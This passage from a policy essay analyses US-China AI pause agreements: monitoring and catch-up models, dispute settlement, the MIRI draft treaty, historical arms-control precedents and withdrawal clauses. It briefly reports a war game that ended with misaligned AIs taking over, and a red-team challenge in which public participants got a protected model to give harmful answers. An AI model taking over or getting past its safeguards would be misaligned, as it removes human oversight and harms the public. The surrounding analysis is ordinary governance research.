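### What would lengthen or shorten it

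| Change to the main example | Catch-up time needed, in months | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Responding takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |

With matched safety research, the follower agrees to do as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by 32%. He applies the same cut to the 10% risk he assumes for cooperation, which raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6. Both countries then have less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring.

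If monitoring costs half as much, a follower that cheats after month 31.8 can't catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends, so that month doesn't mark a breakdown in cooperation. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin, because it would work only if the follower needed at least 13.79 months to catch up, and even on the first day it needs only 12.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, and no evidence establishes how much a government values survival or control. The dates also depend heavily on how fast compute grows. If it doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. The time AI takes to go from automating programming to surpassing human experts hardly affects the result.

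The effect of the level of danger is less obvious. The main example assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race. When Gan raises the risk to 80%, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than resume the race, so its threat to resume racing isn't believable. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, when safety research has made racing safe enough, but cooperation still ends at month 10.4. At a risk of 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that it ends almost immediately.

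Gan also assumes that a follower wins a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. In his simulation, a leader that restarts only after the full pause still reaches AI better than human experts before the follower does. If all that mattered was reaching that point first, the follower's breakout wouldn't be decisive. Gan also fixes the leader's breakout window at 12 months. If growing compute shortened that window too, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

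Rivals that are more alike have less time to cooperate. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the main example's monitoring cost no agreement could begin. If diffusion supplied only 41% of the follower's progress and its own research made up the difference, cooperation would end at month 2.5. A pause with China could therefore be harder to sustain if China no longer depended on American models, even if it were no closer to the frontier.

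In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. Plan A expects to lose track of a similar share of existing chips. A hidden stock of that size may not be negligible if its users can also learn from the leader's published work. But Gan assumes the follower's compute keeps doubling, whereas a hidden project would struggle to get new chips.

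Gan's monitoring cost covers resources such as staff and equipment, but not the danger of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. If Gan's other numbers stay the same, adding a cost for that danger about three-quarters as large as the resource cost would prevent the agreement from starting. Methods that protect secrets could therefore help an agreement more than methods that only save money on inspectors.

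Plan A's pause would last five years, from 2035 to 2040. The plan's compute projections imply a doubling time of about a year, so the response window would shrink more slowly than in Gan's example, but it would have to last much longer. Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or ending the pause earlier. A detection system that takes ten months would be fast enough on the first day, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up, but too slow a year later, when the follower needs 8.61 months.

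The response window shrinks only because both countries keep adding compute, so a freeze on compute, which Davidson prefers for other reasons, would stop it shrinking. But inspectors would then have to watch chip factories as well as data centres, and chipmakers guard their production methods at least as closely as AI companies guard their models.

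## Who decides when the parties disagree

Monitoring can show two governments what a company is doing, but they may still disagree about whether it should stop. The AI Futures Project's scenario for Plan A describes such a dispute over continual learning, in which an AI keeps learning on the job. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results with this technique in 2031. Because all research is open, companies and nonprofits around the world soon notice.

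The technique could be worth a lot of money. But developers show that a model is safe by studying it before release, and that evidence means little if the model can gain new abilities afterwards. The published results would also help any secret project. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, while American regulators and independent risk assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other. Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too, and regulators work out the details.

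### What gives each side leverage

China starts with the advantage in a dispute over a Chinese company's work, because under Plan A each country regulates its own companies. The company keeps making progress while the parties argue, until Beijing stops it.

Open research helps the United States in two ways. American officials learn about the technique early, when the company has invested little in it and would lose less from a ban. American companies can also copy the technique and, since Plan A keeps the United States ahead in compute, run it on more chips. China can't expect to keep the benefits to itself, so it gives up less by accepting a ban on both countries. The United States could threaten to copy the technique, but the threat is less believable the more dangerous American officials say the technique is.

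The argument takes place in public. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that rival companies would try to convince regulators that the work was dangerous. This should expose real flaws, but rivals would have the same incentive even if the technique were safe.

Since a threat to destroy compute wouldn't be believable here, the presidents have to rely on ordinary pressure. Besides trade measures, Kokotajlo mentions not inviting China to the next Olympics. China could respond by withholding rare earths.

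Xi's condition that the United States accept the same ban makes the American objection more credible. If American companies could keep using the technique, Beijing would reasonably suspect Washington of protecting its own industry. The regulators still have to decide what the ban covers, because a model that its developer retrains every night on the day's work is not very different from one that learns continuously.

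### Would rules be better than pressure?

1a3orn objects that Plan A only helps the two powers put pressure on each other with better information, and asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight about and how. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute-settlement procedure meant to produce different results from a plain contest of strength. Plan A explains in detail how governments would see and destroy each other's compute, but says almost nothing about how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that.

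1a3orn thinks this gap would make leaders even less willing to accept MACD. There is also little reason to expect wise decisions from a process that gives the most weight to the strongest countries. In the scenario, these countries choose well, but 1a3orn can't tell whether that is a forecast or a hope. 1a3orn also doesn't think the procedure is missing by accident, since any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

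Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include. He argued that open research with case-by-case bargaining would be a significant improvement on the present situation. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared the arrangement to American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, when officials stayed in constant contact and dealt with problems as they arose, even though the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project. He hopes a more formal process will develop later, with technical experts making many of the judgements.

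The history of the WTO partly supports both views. Under the earlier trade system, a country that lost a case could block the ruling. Since 1995 a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. This rule limited the use of raw pressure for many years. But the United States then showed that a powerful state can disable a procedure it has come to dislike. It blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and in December 2019 the appeals body no longer had enough members to hear cases.

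1a3orn's case for rules is therefore strongest for disputes that matter a good deal but don't threaten a state's survival. Disputes over continual learning are probably of this kind, as are most others a deal would face. No procedure would restrain a government for long if it thought its rival was about to disempower it.

Kokotajlo's comparison with the present is convincing for open research, which would give each government more information without taking away any option it has now. It is less convincing for the whole package, because MACD would expose each country to a threat that doesn't exist today. A government could reasonably want to know how disputes would be settled before accepting that threat.

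*Total research transparency would be nice*, by a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggests that open research would reduce the need for detailed rules. When METR assessed the risks at leading AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact what they had told it. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. If research were open, outsiders could inspect it themselves and object to anything that broke the spirit of a vague rule.

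This is a good argument about enforcing rules that both sides accept. In the 2031 dispute, however, everyone can see the research, and the two governments still disagree about how dangerous it is.

### Who can block a ban, and who can block its removal

When a decision needs the consent of both powers, the one that prefers the existing situation can preserve it by refusing to agree. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether new techniques are allowed until both powers agree to ban them, or banned until both agree to allow them.

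| Decision rule | What happens to the Chinese work | Who can block a ban | Who can block its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both powers must agree to ban | It continues until China agrees | Either power | Either power if a treaty contains the ban, but nobody if each country just keeps its own rule |
| Both powers must agree to permit | It waits until the United States agrees | Nobody, because the ban is already in place | Either power |
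| Majority vote | It depends on the other members | Enough members to prevent a majority | Enough members to prevent a majority |
| Expert body with the final word | It depends on the experts | The experts | The experts |
| Threshold fixed in advance | It stops if the wording covers it | Nobody, once the threshold is in force | Anyone who can block an amendment |
| MIRI draft's executive council | Large training runs can't use the technique | Either power, if the ban is new and lasts more than 30 days | Either power |

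Plan A is closest to the first rule. Its bans are national rules that match each other, so a new American president could lift the American ban without China's consent. China could then respond only by lifting its own ban or going back to making threats.

Requiring both powers' permission would stop more dangerous techniques than requiring only one's, but it would also block more safe ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country's regulators would wrongly approve a dangerous technique 20% of the time and wrongly reject a safe one 30% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, 4% of dangerous techniques get through and 51% of safe ones are blocked. If one country's approval is enough, 36% of dangerous techniques get through and 9% of safe ones are blocked.

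Requiring approval from both powers' regulators would help with Kokotajlo's worry that regulators might approve something dangerous. It would help less than two independent checks, because regulators who read the same research would make some of the same mistakes. Each power could also reject safe techniques to hold back the other's companies.

Majority voting can't settle a dispute between two members, since a majority of two is both of them. Someone else has to cast the deciding vote, and 1a3orn doubts that either power would give other countries that role. China would be especially likely to object if many of the voters were democracies. The members could instead require the consent of both powers and most of the other countries. That would give smaller states some influence, but it would make every decision harder to reach and would not break a deadlock between the two powers.

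An expert body looks more neutral, but governments may not accept its judgement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 survey of how such agreements could end, Lennart Finke notes that a government and an expert council may weigh dangers differently. One may worry mainly about mass unemployment and the other about AI escaping control. Or they may agree on the danger but differ over how cautious to be. Governments would see a binding verdict from the council as a limit on their sovereignty, and would be less likely to sign an agreement that allowed one.

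Finke suggests that the council could answer narrower questions instead. In the 2031 dispute, it might report whether existing safety tests still work on a model that keeps learning after release. American and Chinese experts could perhaps agree on that, leaving their governments to decide how much risk to take.

A threshold fixed in advance avoids a fresh negotiation over each project. Scher and colleagues favour numerical thresholds because they prevent disputes over vague wording. They cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But the two countries then argued about measurement. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, based on seismic readings that seismologists interpreted differently.

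Continual learning would also complicate the thresholds in the MIRI draft, which defines training as any process that optimises a model's weights. A model that adjusted its weights while serving customers would be training all the time, and its training total would keep rising towards the legal limit. If a model instead learned by keeping written notes, with its weights unchanged, that might not count as training, even if the notes made it just as capable.

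### The MIRI draft's executive council

The draft's list of approved training methods is another barrier to new techniques. The treaty's technical body maintains the list, so the Chinese company couldn't use continual learning in a run above 10²² FLOP until the body added it. The United States could veto that addition, so it would get most of what it wanted in this dispute without threatening anyone.

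If a danger comes instead from something the rules already allow, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, could tighten the research rules or lower a training threshold at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. Since the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block approval.

The council also appoints the Director-General, so a power that disliked emergency rules could try to keep the post empty, much as the United States blocked the appointment of WTO judges. Surprise inspections of suspected sites need the council's approval too. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory, although both would keep using their own intelligence services.

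Other countries can't block anything unless they join the council. They may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the council's members agree on it. Washington and Beijing must both agree, which protects them from each other but doesn't protect a third country when they act together. A commenter on 1a3orn's critique argued that the governments running any such plan would benefit from dropping the parts that protect everyone else, such as privacy guarantees.

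### The Baruch Plan and the veto

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a United Nations commission with his government's plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to processing plants, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

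Baruch insisted on punishment for violators. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could veto its decisions, but he said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The Soviet Union refused. The United States had many more supporters at the UN, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any important vote. When the commission approved the plan at the end of 1946, ten members voted for it and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet veto still applied.

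The two sides disagreed about the order of disarmament as well as the veto. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months. Its leaders were also determined to have a bomb, which they tested in 1949, so a compromise on the veto might not have saved the plan.

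Still, Baruch's demand made agreement harder and would have gained the United States very little. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official who had helped draft an earlier version of the plan, opposed the provision for automatic punishment. He thought it added nothing useful and that Moscow would see it as a threat of war. Whatever the voting rules were, punishing a Soviet violation would have required other countries to be willing to fight a great power.

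China would have a similar objection to majority voting on AI if it expected most members to side with the United States. The MIRI draft is more realistic on this point because it doesn't provide for punishing either power by majority vote.

### A commission without votes

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union took a more modest approach. They set up a Standing Consultative Commission of officials from both countries to discuss suspected violations, work out procedures for dismantling weapons and consider changes to the treaty. It met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. It had no neutral chair and could not impose anything, so it could act only when both sides agreed.

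The Standing Consultative Commission resolved several disputes in the 1970s. The United States complained that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar to track ballistic missiles in tests, which could have been a step towards a banned missile-defence system. The activity soon stopped. The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos were hiding them from its satellites, and the United States made the shelters smaller. Because the talks were private, each government could change what it was doing without publicly admitting a violation.

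The commission was much less useful when a government didn't want to give way. In 1983 the United States discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The dispute lasted until 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government, which wanted better relations with the West, admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it.

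The six-year dispute over the radar did little harm because the radar was never finished, but a new AI technique could spread in weeks. Another problem for Plan A is that the argument in its 2031 scenario takes place in public, so a president who gave way would have to do so in front of voters and rivals. Governments could negotiate in private but publish the technical evidence, which would preserve much of the benefit of open research.

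A similar commission could work faster if either power could briefly stop disputed work while they talked. The MIRI draft's 30-day emergency rules are one possible model, although under them the Director-General gives the order. In the 2031 dispute, a 30-day stop would remove the advantage China gets from delay without giving the United States a permanent veto. Each side might abuse this right to slow the other down, so the agreement would need to cap the number of stops, just as the draft limits surprise inspections to 20 a year in each country.

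### How a limit could be relaxed

The two powers may also disagree about when a limit should end. Finke found that earlier treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer offer little guidance. None of those he examined named an achievement that would end the treaty, and most of their exit rules cover states that want to leave early.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice a state must give to leave |
|---|---|---|
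| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until a member left | Two years |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months |
| START nuclear treaty, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months |
| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years |
| MIRI draft | Unlimited | 12 months |
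| Finke's proposal | Five years, then new conditions | Four months |

For AI, Finke would raise the compute limit in steps as the parties met agreed conditions. This makes each decision less dangerous than ending the agreement all at once, but the parties still have to choose the conditions. He looks for conditions that track the danger, leave little doubt about whether the parties have met them, respect sovereignty and have worked before. These aims conflict. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is better evidence, but it is harder to judge.

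He cites a test in which paid volunteers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model. None of them got it to answer all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. If governments had relaxed a limit after the first test, they would have acted on false reassurance.

Other conditions can be manipulated. If governments agreed to relax the limit after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. If they agreed to relax it only after starting a joint international AI project that had to include a particular country, that country could keep the limit in force by refusing to join.

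Finke therefore recommends settling the conditions later. The limit would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose what the parties must achieve before relaxing it. The parties would have to agree to the proposal. If they couldn't, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before settling on binding limits. The limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI moves much faster, so Finke would have the restrictions apply from the first day.

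This would give the new organisation time to learn, and requiring the parties' consent would protect them from conditions that were far too strict or too lax. But it would also favour any party that wanted to race, because an extension needs agreement. A government tired of the limit could refuse both the proposed conditions and more time, then wait for the five years to run out. Finke himself warns that AI developers who expected a fixed term to end would spend its last months preparing to speed up.

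Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the limit continues until both powers agree to lift it. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have a record of success over many years and experts agree that their methods work. A cautious government could keep the limit for decades unless the other persuaded it to lift the limit or withdrew from the agreement.

Kokotajlo would decide the length of Plan A's pause as it went along. He told 80,000 Hours that he would extend it if alignment research was going badly, and might shorten it if the research was going well and the next American administration had already said it wouldn't continue the pause. In one of his group's war games, the two powers restricted compute without opening up their research, and alignment improved little over a couple of years. Then a new administration lifted the restrictions, development sped up, and misaligned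 AIs took over. The outcome reflects the players' assumptions, but a real limit could plausibly end the same way, before anyone has used the time well.

### Leaving early

Most arms treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002, arguing that it needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and left in 2003, though many other members still don't recognise its withdrawal. States can also stop cooperating without formally leaving, as Russia did when it suspended participation in New START in 2023.

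To justify four months' notice, Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that was far behind in AI but has just obtained enough chips for a training run at the legal limit. It is starting to build a data centre for them, and Finke argues that the members should be free to resume development in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre, which draws as much power as a large power station produces, is 12 months. However, the fastest anyone has completed a frontier data centre is about four months, so Finke chose four. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

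He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He would also need to revise the four-month period if construction became faster, or if members could reliably detect an outsider's chips in advance.

His reasoning fits the United States and China less well when each is mainly worried about the other. Both already have large data centres, so a state that gave notice could spend the four months preparing its software and staff, then start training as soon as the notice period ended. The other power would need time to detect this and respond, and construction times are little help in estimating how much. The MIRI draft's 12 months would give it more warning. But if an outsider could build a frontier data centre in four months, a member that had given notice would still be bound by the limit for another eight.
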